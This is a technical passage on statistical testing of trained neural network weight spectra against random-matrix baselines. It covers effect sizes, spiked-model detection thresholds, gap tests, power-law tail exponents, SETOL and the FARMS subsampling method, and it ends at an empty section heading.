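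The test can also treat each row as an observation and each column as a variable. The covariance of the variables is then exactly spherical, because no input direction is special, but for a square matrix R is unchanged and the z-score is still 80. A researcher who took the rejection as evidence of a special input direction would be wrong. *On structure testing for component covariance matrices of a high-dimensional mixture* (2017) proves a similar general result. When data come from a mixture of populations, John's test rejects sphericity with probability close to 1 in large samples even if the covariance is spherical.

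*High-dimensional covariance matrices in elliptical distributions with application to spherical test* (2018) develops tests that allow each observation its own random scale. Their power approaches 1 even if the departure shrinks as the matrix grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

Some errors in the baseline don't grow this way. *On the sphericity test with large-dimensional observations* (2013) corrects John's test for non-Gaussian data. As n grows, the effect of non-Gaussian entries on R shrinks as fast as R's standard deviation, so testing a matrix with uniform entries against a Gaussian baseline lowers the z-score by about 0.6 whether n is 64 or 4,096. Unequal row scales are a bigger problem because they change the limiting shape of the spectrum.

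### From a departure to learned structure

In the 2026 blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, marked as work in progress, Angerami compares attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, with simulated random matrices. Angerami calls any departure from the baseline "by construction, a signal of learned structure". Staats and colleagues are more cautious and treat deviations as evidence for learning. They also compare the singular vectors with the main directions in the layer's inputs and find considerable overlap wherever the spectrum departs from the random prediction.

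Written out in full, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Before training, the entries were independent draws from one Gaussian distribution.
2. The trained matrix is not a plausible draw from that distribution.
3. Only training changed the matrix.
4. So training caused the departure.
5. So the departure is structure that the network learned.

The premises are close enough to true for many models, and if they hold, training caused the departure. Multiplying two weight matrices together, as an attention head does, can't by itself explain a clearly non-Gaussian distribution of entries. Simulations in Angerami's companion post, *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, show that the entries of such a product are still very nearly Gaussian.

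The problem is the last step, from what training caused to what the network learned. In the usual sense, a network has learned something if its weights now reflect a pattern in the data that helps it with its task, but training can change a weight matrix in several other ways. Defining "learned structure" as anything training leaves behind would make the step valid, but then calling a structure "learned" would only mean that training caused it.

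**Row scales.** Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights (one row of the matrix) and its added constant by 1.1, then dividing its outgoing weights by 1.1, leaves the network's function exactly the same. If half the rows of an untrained layer with 4,096 units are multiplied by 0.9 and the other half by 1.1, with the next layer adjusted to compensate, the layer's z-score becomes 80 even though the network has learned nothing and its outputs are unchanged.

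Attention allows a similar exchange. A head scores pairs of words using its query weights and key weights, and multiplying one set by a number while dividing the other by it leaves the scores unchanged. According to the companion post, the query weights of the 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer started with the same spread but had clearly different ones after training. Some of these differences may well be useful to the model, but a test on the query matrix can't distinguish these from differences that the key weights cancel.

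Ordinary weight decay scales the whole spectrum uniformly, as *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) notes, so on its own it leaves R unchanged. Combined with learning, it can change R, because the updates keep rebuilding the directions the network uses while the leftover noise decays. Suppose the updates hold one singular value at 1.5 times the original edge of the bulk while decay halves the noise. That singular value is then three times the new edge, so the outlier looks twice as strong although the direction it represents hasn't changed.

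*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracked singular values during training and found that stronger weight decay concentrated the spectrum in fewer directions, until very strong decay made the weights collapse. Martin and Mahoney saw a similar concentration in a small image network after adding a penalty on large weights. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, however, counted the outliers that remain after a matrix's entries are shuffled and found that weight decay reduced their number. The size and even the direction of a change in departure from the random baseline can therefore come from a training setting rather than from the data.

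Training adds noise to the weights because it estimates each update from a small random batch of examples. If this noise were independent and equally large in every entry, it would only change the scale of the matrix. But the update from a single example multiplies each of the layer's inputs by each of the errors at its outputs, so columns with larger inputs receive more noise. If every update had a random sign, the network would not improve, but the matrix's columns would still come to differ in scale, and a large enough matrix would fail the test. The departure would contain information about the inputs that the network had not learned to use.

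Martin and Mahoney's experiments on batch size show how much such settings can matter. They trained their image network on the same data with batches of between 2 and 500 examples. With batches of 250 or more, the spectrum of a 4,096 by 384 layer looked random. With batches of 32, several eigenvalues lay outside the bulk, and with batches of 2, the spectrum had a heavy tail. They argue that small batches let the network learn finer correlations in the data, and accuracy on new images did mostly improve as the batches got smaller. At the smallest sizes, though, accuracy fell while the spectrum kept moving further from the random baseline. Smaller batches also mean noisier updates and more of them per pass through the data, so the experiment doesn't separate finer learning from these effects.

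Even a departure that comes from the data may not be useful. The outliers that survive shuffling appeared in networks whose accuracy on new examples was falling after very long training, but *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* reports that such outliers can be useful, harmful or benign.

### What to report beside the z-score

The simplest remedy is to report the effect size alongside the z-score. For the matrix with unequal rows, a researcher could write that R is 2.039, compared with 2.000 for a random matrix, with a z-score of 80. This shows the reader that the difference is real and that it is about 2 percent. A researcher who suspects unequal row scales can also measure them directly or use a baseline that preserves them.

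Effect sizes matter most when comparing layers of different sizes. Two layers with the same row differences have the same shift in R, but their z-scores are 10 at n = 512 and 80 at n = 4,096, which could suggest that the larger layer learned eight times as much. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports the participation ratio as a share of the available directions, and finds it close to the random value in most GPT-2 heads and lower in larger models. Because this share is not a z-score, the shrinking spread of the baseline can't have produced the trend. The random value must still be calculated for each model's own matrix shape.

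The measure should also not depend on the overall scale of the weights. The language models Mistral 7B and LLaMA 3.1 8B have the same layer dimensions, but the companion post found that the standard deviations of their query and key weights differ by a factor of 5 to 10. The post suggests that the models may divide their attention scores by different constants. A scale-dependent measure would show a large difference between the two models even if their weights differed only in scale.

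A change in average variance can also hide differences between the variances. Ledoit and Wolf studied a second statistic, which compares the covariance matrix with a fixed matrix without first dividing by the average variance. In the simulations where half of the variables had a variance of 0.5, the lower average variance reduced this statistic by more than the unequal variances increased it. With 64 variables and 64 observations, the test had a power of 0.00, compared with 0.95 for John's test.

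A component with a small effect size can still be important. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) kept the 50 largest components of the change in each weight matrix of some small networks. These held about 88 percent of the total squared change, but the networks performed no better than chance until the number of components reached about 80 to 100.

Researchers also tend to test every matrix in a model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 1,200 heads. If all of them were random, about 60 would fail a test at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.00004, which corresponds to a one-sided z-score of 3.9. A researcher who estimates p-values by simulation would need at least 23,999 random matrices to get a p-value that small. The correction reduces false positives from chance, but a z-score of 80 caused by uneven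 rows would survive it for any realistic number of tests.

### How many random matrices to draw

For a spectral average at n = 4,096, one random matrix is nearly enough to estimate the baseline. Its R will typically lie within 0.0005 of the baseline mean, much smaller than the shift of 0.039 in the example. Physicists call a quantity self-averaging when its variance becomes negligible relative to its squared mean as the system grows, so one large sample can stand in for the average over many.

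A single draw can't show how much draws vary, so calculating a z-score requires either a formula for that variation, such as 2/n, or more draws. Ten draws give the standard deviation to within about 24 percent, and a hundred give it to within about 7 percent. Either is precise enough for a departure of 80 standard deviations.

At n = 64, the baseline standard deviation is 0.031. The difference between the matrix with unequal rows and a single random matrix has a standard deviation of about 0.044, which is larger than the shift. Averaging 100 random matrices reduces the error in the baseline mean to about 0.003, but the one matrix under test still varies by chance, so the expected z-score is only 1.3 however many random matrices the researcher draws.

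The number of random draws needed also depends on the statistic. One draw is too few for the smallest singular value of a square matrix, whatever the matrix's size. Martin and Mahoney recommend shuffling a matrix at least 100 times when estimating its noise level from the shuffled spectrum. For the R of their 4,096 by 384 layer, one shuffle would be enough, because R varies by only about 0.05 percent across random draws.

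None of these draws measures how much the trained matrix would change if the network were retrained. Martin and Mahoney trained their small network 10 times for several of their comparisons, with different random starting weights, and found that the largest eigenvalue varied from run to run. They stress that this variation is not a finite-size effect of the sort random matrix theory describes, and that its distribution can be quite different. Suppose two training methods give 4,096 by 4,096 layers with R of 2.04 and 2.05. The difference of 0.01 is 20 baseline standard deviations, but if repeated runs of the same method vary by 0.02, it is only half the ordinary variation between runs and is no evidence that the methods differ.

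## Learned structure that a random baseline can miss

Uneven row scales can give a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix a z-score of 80 without changing anything the network does. Conversely, a matrix can contain a pattern that the network relies on and still look no different from a random baseline in tests. This can happen when the pattern is too weak to show in the spectrum or when the pattern itself looks random.

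### The spiked model

Suppose training teaches a layer to respond to one input direction v with one output direction u, where both vectors have length one. This adds a multiple of uvᵀ to the weight matrix. Statisticians call the addition a spike, and the spiked model treats the trained matrix as

$$W = G + t\,s\sqrt{n}\;uv^{T}$$

where G is a Gaussian matrix whose entries have standard deviation s, and t is the strength of the spike. The factor s√n puts t in the same units as the bulk, which runs from 0 to 2 for a square matrix.

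A weak spike leaves the largest singular value where it was. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp transition of this kind in the covariance matrices of complex-valued data, and researchers call it the BBP transition after them. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved a version that applies to W. As the matrix grows at a fixed aspect ratio c, an outlier separates from the bulk only if

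$$t > c^{1/4},$$

and its position, in units of s√n, then approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{(1+t^2)(c+t^2)}}{t}.$$

For a square matrix, the threshold is 1 and the outlier sits at t + 1/t.

They also calculated the squared overlap between the top singular vectors and the true directions u and v. This is the square of the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 if they coincide and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For a square matrix, it approaches 1 − 1/t² for both the left and right singular vectors. A spike with t = 2 gives an outlier at 2.5 and a squared overlap of 0.75. With t = 1.2, the outlier is at 2.033, barely outside the bulk, and the squared overlap is 0.31. Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero, so the top singular vectors don't reveal the learned direction either.

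For a square matrix, the outlier's position z is where the average of z/(z² − σ²) over all the singular values σ of the noise equals 1/t. Outside the bulk, this average is (z − √(z² − 4))/2. It equals 1 at the edge and falls as z increases, so it can equal 1/t only if t is greater than 1, which is the threshold. The solution is z = t + 1/t.

A less formal explanation considers how far the matrix stretches v. Gaussian noise stretches a direction chosen in advance by a factor very close to 1. The output from the spike is nearly perpendicular to the output from the noise, so together they stretch v by √(1 + t²). At t = 0.9 this is 1.35, much more than for an ordinary direction, but the spike is still hidden because the noise stretches some directions by nearly 2. With a spike just above the threshold, the matrix stretches v by only about 1.41, but there is still an outlier because the matrix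 stretches some mixture of v and those directions by more than 2.

In thin matrices, the two singular vectors are not equally reliable. The squared overlap is

$$1-\frac{c(1+t^2)}{t^2(t^2+c)} \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\frac{c+t^2}{t^2(t^2+1)}$$

for the vector with m entries and the vector with n entries, respectively. In a 4,096 by 64 matrix, a spike with t = 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.35. The top input direction, with 64 entries, has a squared overlap of 0.71 with the true one. For the output direction, with 4,096 entries, the figure is only 0.15.

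### Stronger evidence, but the same threshold

The table shows what happens to a spike with t = 1.2 as a square matrix grows. The second column gives the Tracy-Widom approximation to the mean and standard deviation of the largest singular value without a spike. The third compares the outlier's limiting position, 2.033, with those values.

| Side n | Largest singular value of a random matrix | z-score at t = 1.2 | Strength that gives z = 3 |
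|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.943 ± 0.051 | 1.8 | 1.37 |
| 512 | 1.987 ± 0.013 | 3.7 | 1.17 |
| 4096 | 1.997 ± 0.003 | 12 | 1.08 |

At n = 64 the limiting formula is only a rough guide and the outlier's position varies by several hundredths between draws, so a single matrix could easily show nothing unusual, whereas the same spike is unmistakable at n = 4,096.

A larger matrix makes weaker spikes detectable, but only those with t above 1. The outlier lies (t − 1)²/t beyond the edge, while the largest singular value of a random matrix varies by roughly n^(−2/3). For the outlier to stand out, t must exceed 1 by roughly n^(−1/3), which is 0.25 at n = 64 and 0.06 at n = 4,096. This margin shrinks towards zero as n grows, but a spike with t = 0.9 produces no outlier however large the matrix is.

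How easily a learned component can be seen as networks grow depends on how t changes. Suppose the component has norm 1, so that an input along its direction keeps its length, and the noise has s = 0.02 at every size. The edge of the bulk moves outwards as the matrix grows, so t falls from 6.25 at n = 64 to 0.78 at n = 4,096. The component stops standing out from the bulk at n = 2,500, even though its effect on the input is the same at every size.

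Suppose instead that the component's entries keep a typical size of 0.001, one twentieth of the noise. Its norm grows in proportion to n and the edge only in proportion to √n, so t rises from 0.4 at n = 64 to 3.2 at n = 4,096, crossing the threshold at n = 400. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one pattern is visible once its entries are about 1.6 percent as large as the noise. If s is proportional to 1/√n, a component of fixed norm has the same t at every size. The effect of width therefore depends on both the initialization and the training method. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) studies how the spectra of hidden layers evolve when wide networks train.

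### Can another test find a weaker spike?

The largest singular value is only one statistic, and a researcher might hope that an average over the whole spectrum would do better. For a square matrix, a spike adds t² to the sum of the eigenvalues, in units of ns², and t⁴ + 4t² to the sum of their squares. Without the spike these sums are about n and 2n. The statistic R, the normalised second moment, therefore becomes

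$$R \approx 2 + \frac{t^4}{n}.$$

Since R has a standard deviation of 2/n, the z-score for a single spike is t⁴/2 at every matrix size. This is 0.33 for t = 0.9 and only 1.0 for t = 1.2. For the t = 1.2 spike, the largest singular value has a z-score of 12 at n = 4,096. R works better when there are many weak spikes. Ten perpendicular spikes with t = 0.9 produce no outlier, but their effects on R add up to a z-score of 3.3.

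Jung, Chung and Lee (2023), in *Detection problems in the spiked matrix models*, built a test that uses averages over the whole spectrum and doesn't require knowing the distribution of the signal or the noise. But according to *On the detection of low rank matrices in the high-dimensional regime* (2018), when a single spike in Gaussian noise is weaker than the threshold, no test can have rates of false alarms and missed spikes that both fall to zero as the matrix grows. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* (2018) cites a related result for a covariance model whose spike has a random direction. Below the threshold, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour a spike over pure noise, converges to a normal distribution, so evidence for the spike stops accumulating as the matrix grows.

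These limits apply when the researcher doesn't know the spike's direction. If the input direction v is known, for instance from the layer's inputs, the squared length of Wv is a far more sensitive statistic. Divided by ns², it averages 1 for a random matrix, with a standard deviation of √(2/n), and 1 + t² for a spiked one. A spike with t = 0.9 has a z-score of 4.6 at n = 64 and 37 at n = 4,096, although it produces no outlier at either size. Partial knowledge of the spike can also help. *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model* mentions non-rigorous arguments that for some kinds of spike, estimation is possible below the spectral threshold but takes a lot of computation.

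Detection also depends on the type of noise. Jung and colleagues show that when the noise isn't Gaussian, applying a suitable function to every entry before computing the spectrum improves detection. With orthogonal starting weights, whose singular values all equal 1, there is no detection threshold, because Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that any added component, however weak, moves one singular value above 1 and another below it. A component of norm 0.1 moves them to about 1.05 and 0.95. The same component would not stand out in a Gaussian matrix, because the matrix's singular values are too widely spread.

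### How Thamm and colleagues tested trained networks

Real layers don't come with a known spike, so researchers test them for any sign of structure. Thamm and colleagues tested networks of very different sizes. They trained fully connected networks and a small convolutional one on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and downloaded three larger image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19. The networks they trained classified every training image correctly. On new images, the fully connected ones were about 55 percent accurate and the convolutional one 78.5 percent.

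The first comparison concerned the shape of the spectrum. In the main example, a 512 by 512 layer, several singular values lay beyond the range of the random matrix, and the rest formed a bulk close to the original one, but the strict Marchenko-Pastur law no longer fitted. That law has one adjustable parameter, s, which sets both edges and the height of the curve. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fitted the upper edge and s separately. They interpret the extra parameter as estimating the share of the spectrum that still follows the law. For a square matrix with its lower edge at zero, this share is the square of the ratio of the fitted upper edge to 2s√n, so an edge 5 percent below its strict position implies a share of 90 percent. Because the extra parameter also lets the curve fit a bulk that training has stretched or squeezed, a good fit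 is weaker evidence of randomness than agreement with the strict law would be.

Next they examined the gaps between neighbouring singular values. They first rescaled the spectrum so that the average gap was 1 everywhere, a step called unfolding. Random matrix theory predicts that the gaps x then follow the density

$$p(x) = \frac{\pi x}{2}\,e^{-\pi x^2/4},$$

which is zero at x = 0. In all 22 layers that they tabulate, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant departure from this density. The p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.99.

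A related test, the number variance, covers longer stretches of the spectrum by measuring how much the number of singular values varies across intervals of the same length. For intervals that contain 10 values on average, a random matrix gives a variance of about 0.9, whereas independent values would give 10. The trained layers stayed close to the random-matrix prediction.

The singular vectors gave a different result. Thamm and colleagues averaged the p-values from their bell-curve test over groups of 15 neighbouring vectors. In the fully connected layers, most groups looked random, but the p-values dropped for vectors with the largest singular values, so they concluded that the learned information is concentrated there. In the convolutional layer, vectors with the smallest singular values also departed from randomness, although Thamm and colleagues consider that analysis less reliable because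 the matrix has a rank of only 300.

Thamm and colleagues also examined Martin and Mahoney's claim that the largest eigenvalues of many trained layers follow a power law. A Hill plot estimates the exponent from the local slope of the distribution, and it should be flat wherever a single power law holds. Most of the study's plots had no flat region. Formal tests rejected a simple power law in six of eight layers, in one of them because a power law with a cut-off fitted better. Thamm and colleagues therefore treat the fitted exponent as a rough description of a spectrum.

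### What a passed test leaves open

Thamm and colleagues infer from the gap and number-variance tests that most of each weight matrix remains random after training, but their own experiments give reasons to doubt this.

Three versions of the 512-unit network were trained with different values of a setting that controls how far the weights move. The "lazy" version, whose weights barely moved, reached 50.4 percent accuracy on new images. An intermediate version reached 55.2 percent, and a "rich" version, whose weights moved a lot, reached 52.7 percent. The rich network had more outliers than the intermediate one, and its singular vectors departed from randomness at both ends of the spectrum. The lazy network's spectrum had hardly changed. Yet all three networks passed the gap and number-variance tests, so these tests couldn't distinguish a layer that training had changed substantially from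 one it had barely changed. The rich network is also an exception to the claim in *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices* that significant departures from randomness appear only at the largest singular values.

In the lazy network, the singular values of the difference matrix W − W₀ didn't follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the singular vectors for the largest values deviated from randomness. The gaps between the singular values still matched the random prediction, so such a match doesn't show that training left the weights unchanged.

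The gap test also can't detect differences in row scale. Unfolding removes the overall shape of the spectrum, and the gap statistics that remain are the same for a very wide class of random matrices. A matrix whose row scales differ by 10 percent should pass the gap test at n = 4,096, even though R rejects it with a z-score of 80.

The singular-vector test checks only the distribution of a vector's entries, so a learned direction passes as random if its entries happen to follow a bell curve, even if its singular value is far outside the bulk. The test also becomes more sensitive as vectors get longer. With 512 entries, it rejects at the 5 percent level only if the observed and predicted cumulative distributions differ somewhere by more than about 0.06. With 4,096 entries, a difference of about 0.02 is enough. A small irregularity that the test treats as noise in a narrow layer can therefore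 count as information in a wide one.

Subtracting the starting weights can reveal a learned component that is too weak to detect in the trained weights. Suppose training adds a spike with t = 0.5 to a square layer, along with random changes one tenth as large as the starting weights. In W, the spike is well below the threshold. In W − W₀, the noise is ten times smaller. Relative to that noise, t is 5 and the outlier is at 5.2, far beyond the edge at 2.

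Even this fails in an example from Thamm and colleagues, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher of the same design with random weights. If the student ends up with the teacher's weights, every entry of its matrices is learned, but each matrix is an ordinary Gaussian draw, with no outlier and with random singular vectors and random gaps between singular values. Subtracting the student's initial weights doesn't help either, because the difference between two independent Gaussian matrices is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation √2 times as large if both had the same scale.

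Comparing the student with a second one would reveal the learning, even if each weight matrix looks random on its own. If both students reproduce the teacher's weights, their matrices agree entry by entry once the researcher puts the hidden units in the same order. Two unrelated 512 by 512 random matrices would have a correlation of only about 0.002.

Real tasks may differ from this example. Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification suits their tests because networks can store the learned rule in a few directions. They leave open how well the tests work for other problems.

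### When outliers appear during training

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, calculated when a learned direction first becomes visible. In their simplest model, the teacher is a rank-one matrix W* = uvᵀ of norm 1, and the student is a single layer without any nonlinearity. The student starts from a random matrix W₀ whose entries have variance σ² divided by the longer side. With unlimited data and inputs that vary equally in all directions, each training step of size ε moves the student a fraction ε of the way to the teacher. After k steps,

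$$W_k = (1-\epsilon)^k\, W_0 + \left[1-(1-\epsilon)^k\right] W^*.$$

The noise shrinks while the spike grows. An outlier appears once their ratio passes the threshold c^(1/4), which happens after

$$k_c = -\frac{\ln(1 + c^{1/4}\sigma)}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

steps. For c = 0.5 and σ = 1, this is about 6 steps with ε = 0.1 and about 61 with ε = 0.01.

By the time the outlier appears, the student has already acquired 46 percent of the teacher's matrix, and its squared error has fallen by about 70 percent. A researcher who tested the weights just before this transition would find no sign of the teacher in the top of the spectrum.

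In simulations of a single step with matrices whose shorter side was only 100, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the bulk for small step sizes and followed the predicted path once the step size passed the critical value. Park and colleagues repeated the overlap measurements with sides from 128 to 1,024 and found that the results approached the theoretical predictions as the matrices grew.

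The assumption that the noise shrinks is important. In the trained image network that Thamm and colleagues studied, the bulk kept roughly its original width. If the noise in the linear model stayed constant, a student with σ = 1 would have to learn 84 percent of the teacher before an outlier appeared. With σ = 1.2, no outlier would appear even if the student learned all of it.

For networks without a known teacher, Park and colleagues compared the leading singular vectors of runs with different random starts. They tested this method on a network with one hidden layer that estimates people's ages from photographs. In a random baseline, the expected overlap between two sets of k directions is k divided by the number of inputs. Where training worked well, the leading directions overlapped much more than this. With small step sizes and poor results, the overlap stayed at the random level.

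Agreement between runs does not prove that they learned the task. When the steps were too large, the leading direction again agreed across runs, but it largely matched the main patterns of variation in the photographs. Park and colleagues attribute this to the trace of the inputs that even incoherent errors leave in the weights, which the runs shared because they had seen the same photographs. The evidence from real images comes from only one dataset and only the first layer. For nonlinear networks, their calculations mostly cover only the first training step.

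Outliers can also disappear. In the linear model with as many training examples as inputs, Park and colleagues found an outlier after one step only within a limited range of step sizes, because larger steps also widened the bulk. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) similarly finds that, when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, an outlier aligned with the teacher can emerge partway through training and later sink back into the bulk, after which the teacher's direction can't be reconstructed. A comparison that uses only the final weights would miss the outlier, but weights saved earlier in the run could show it.

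## Matrix shape and power-law measures

So far, we have compared each trained matrix with a random matrix of the same size. Many researchers skip this step and compare layers directly with one another, using a single number computed from each spectrum. A popular choice is the tail exponent α, which measures how quickly the spectrum thins out towards its largest eigenvalues. But the layers of a network rarely have the same shape, and the bulk of a random matrix's spectrum is relatively narrower when the matrix is thinner. A square layer and a thin one can therefore have very different exponents even before training.

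### The phases of training

In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) treat a trained weight matrix as a random part plus a learned part. They sort layers into phases by how much of the spectrum the learned part accounts for.

| Phase | Appearance of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues spill just past the edge |
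| Bulk+spikes | Some outliers lie well beyond a clear edge |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and the bulk trails off towards large values |
| Heavy-tailed | A power law fits better than any Marchenko-Pastur curve |
| Rank-collapse | Many eigenvalues fall to zero |

They call these the "5+1" phases because the last is a failure caused by too much regularization, which is anything that stops a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

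Martin and Mahoney's example of bulk+spikes is a 2,450 by 500 layer of LeNet5, a digit-reading network from 1998 that they retrained. The Marchenko-Pastur law fits most of its eigenvalues, up to an edge at about 3.5, and the largest outliers reach about 25. A 9,216 by 4,096 layer of AlexNet has eigenvalues over a similar range, but they found no visible edge in its spectrum. The bulk decays gradually into a tail, to which they fitted a power law with α = 2.29.

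A power law here means that the density of eigenvalues λ falls as λ^(−α). The density is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and a smaller α gives a heavier tail. Such a tail has no natural boundary between noise and signal. Martin and Mahoney found heavy tails in nearly all the large networks they examined and called this heavy-tailed self-regularization, because training produces it even without an explicit penalty on the weights.

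Martin and Mahoney model these layers by analogy with matrices whose independent entries are heavy-tailed. If the chance that an entry exceeds x falls as x^(−μ), they give α = 1 + μ/2 for the spectrum of a very large matrix, although this conflicts with universality for μ between 2 and 4. According to *SETOL*, the entries of real layers almost always follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. The heavy tail in the spectrum must then come from correlations between entries, which Martin and Mahoney believe the network picks up from its training data. On this view, a layer with a smaller α has learned more of the correlations in the data, until α reaches some lower limit.

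### Fitting the exponent

Even a good power law describes only the upper tail of a spectrum, so the researcher has to decide where the tail begins. Martin and Mahoney use a method that tries many cutoffs. For each one, it finds the α that makes the eigenvalues above the cutoff most probable, then measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. It keeps the cutoff with the smallest gap. Two quite different cutoffs can give almost equally small gaps, as they do in the VGG19 layer that *SETOL* uses as an example.

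Martin and Mahoney warn that this method works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5. They tested it on random matrices with heavy-tailed entries and found that the errors also depend on the aspect ratio.

Hu and colleagues use a simpler method, the Hill estimator. Put the eigenvalues in descending order, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ, and choose how many of them, k, belong to the tail. Then

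$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}.$$

The formula works because, for values drawn from a power law, the logarithm of a value's ratio to the cutoff averages 1/(α − 1). The estimator computes that average and solves for α. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the ratios, so the estimate stays the same.

The estimate depends strongly on k. Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. With k = 3, the cutoff is 1 and the estimate is 1.72. The estimate rises to 1.96 with k = 2 and 2.44 with k = 1. A small k also makes the estimate noisy. For independent values from a true power law, the typical error in α − 1 is 1/√k of its value, or 14 percent with 50 eigenvalues and 2 percent with 2,048. But a large k counts many eigenvalues from the bulk as part of the tail.

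### The exponent of pure noise

The estimator gives a number for any spectrum, including one without a power-law tail. The table shows its value for Gaussian matrices, calculated from the Marchenko-Pastur law. These values are exact only for very large matrices with the same aspect ratios.

| Shape of random matrix | α from the top half of the eigenvalues | α from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.1 | 6.5 |
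| 512 × 100 | 3.8 | 12 |
| 4096 × 64 | 10.6 | 34 |

All of these spectra stop at a sharp edge. A thinner matrix has eigenvalues that are closer together in relative terms, so the logarithms in the formula are smaller and the estimate is larger. Moving the cutoff towards the edge has the same effect.

Treating a smaller α as a sign of better training is misleading when layers have different shapes. With the cutoff at the median, a trained 512 by 100 layer with α = 3 would look worse than an untrained square layer, even though its α is well below that of an untrained layer of its own shape.

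Using a fixed k causes a similar problem, because α then changes with the number of eigenvalues. With k = 50, a 100 × 100 random matrix has an α of about 2.1, because k covers half of its eigenvalues. For a 4,096 × 4,096 random matrix, the same k covers only the top 1.2 percent, close to the edge, and α is about 27. Two layers are comparable only if the researcher uses the same cutoff rule for both and knows what α that rule gives for a random matrix of each layer's shape.

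### SETOL and the ideal exponent

In *SETOL*, Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs try to derive the link between the exponent and a layer's quality, meaning its contribution to accuracy on new examples. They treat the trained layer as a teacher and consider random student layers whose spectra have the same limiting shape. They define the layer's quality as the average overlap between students and teacher. They assume that the components that help with new examples lie in the tail of the spectrum, so that a network reduced to those components would make about the same test errors as the full network.

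They propose two conditions for an ideally trained layer. One is α = 2, which Martin and Mahoney's earlier work had already suggested. The other, the ERG condition, comes from the new derivation and takes its name from a technique in physics, the exact renormalization group. It requires the eigenvalues in the tail to multiply to 1, or equivalently

$$\sum_{\text{tail}} \ln\lambda_i = 0.$$

Martin and Hinrichs report that in a small three-layer network and in large pretrained models, the two conditions come closest to holding at the same time when α is just above 2. They interpret values below 2 as a sign of possible overfitting in the layer, values from 2 to 6 as normal for good networks, and values above 6 as uninformative. In large, well-trained networks, 80 to 90 percent of layers fall between 2 and 6. That range is wide, and the part above 3.5 is outside the range where Martin and Mahoney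 found their fitting method reliable.

The two conditions agree even though they measure different things. The exponent does not depend on the scale of the weights, whereas doubling every weight multiplies each eigenvalue by 4 and breaks the ERG condition. The ERG condition therefore depends on how the researcher normalises the matrix.

*SETOL* points out that the variance of a power law is infinite when α is below 2, but this is a weak argument for giving α = 2 a special role, because the variance is infinite for any α up to 3. The mean does become infinite at α = 2. However, a real layer has finitely many eigenvalues, so its mean and variance are both finite, and the case for 2 as a boundary has to rest on experiments.

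The ideal value of 2 also applies only to the fitting method that Martin and Hinrichs use, which chooses the cutoff and α together. The Hill estimator with a cutoff at the median gives an α of 2.1 for a square matrix of pure noise, so a researcher who applied *SETOL*'s scale to those estimates would rate an untrained layer as close to ideal.

### How Hu and colleagues remove the effect of shape

Hu and colleagues studied how matrix shape affects methods that use α to make decisions. One such method, TempBalance, sets the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, separately for each layer. It gives larger steps to layers with a higher α because it treats them as undertrained.

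The main example is the last layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on the small images of CIFAR-100. The layer turns 512 internal features into scores for the dataset's 100 categories, so its weight matrix is 512 by 100. This shape alone raises α, so TempBalance gives the layer too high a learning rate. TempBalance originally avoided this problem by excluding the first and last layers, along with others that have few eigenvalues.

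An untrained network gives the clearest evidence of the bias, because all its layers are equally untrained. Hu and colleagues measured randomly initialized copies of two other image classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19. The usual method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, and the last layer's exponent rose as they widened the network.

Their remedy, FARMS (fixed-aspect-ratio matrix subsampling), measures every layer through windows of the same shape:

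1. Choose an aspect ratio for the windows and use it for every layer. Square windows worked best in their tests.
2. Slide a window across the weight matrix to cut out several submatrices, which may overlap. For the 512 by 100 layer, they used nine windows of 100 by 100.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of each submatrix multiplied by its transpose.
4. Pool the eigenvalues from all the windows, which amounts to averaging their histograms.
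5. Apply the Hill estimator to the pooled list.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and its weights form a separate matrix for each position within the filter. For these layers, Hu and colleagues pool the eigenvalues across filter positions, compute an exponent for each window location and average the exponents.

On the untrained networks, FARMS gave nearly the same exponent for every layer, and widening the network no longer changed it. Comparing each layer with a random matrix of the same shape would also reveal the bias, without cutting up the matrix. But this comparison alone would not put the layers on a common scale, because a fall in α from 3.8 to 3 in a thin layer might not mean the same thing as a fall from 2.1 to 1.7 in a square one.

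### Pruning and training results

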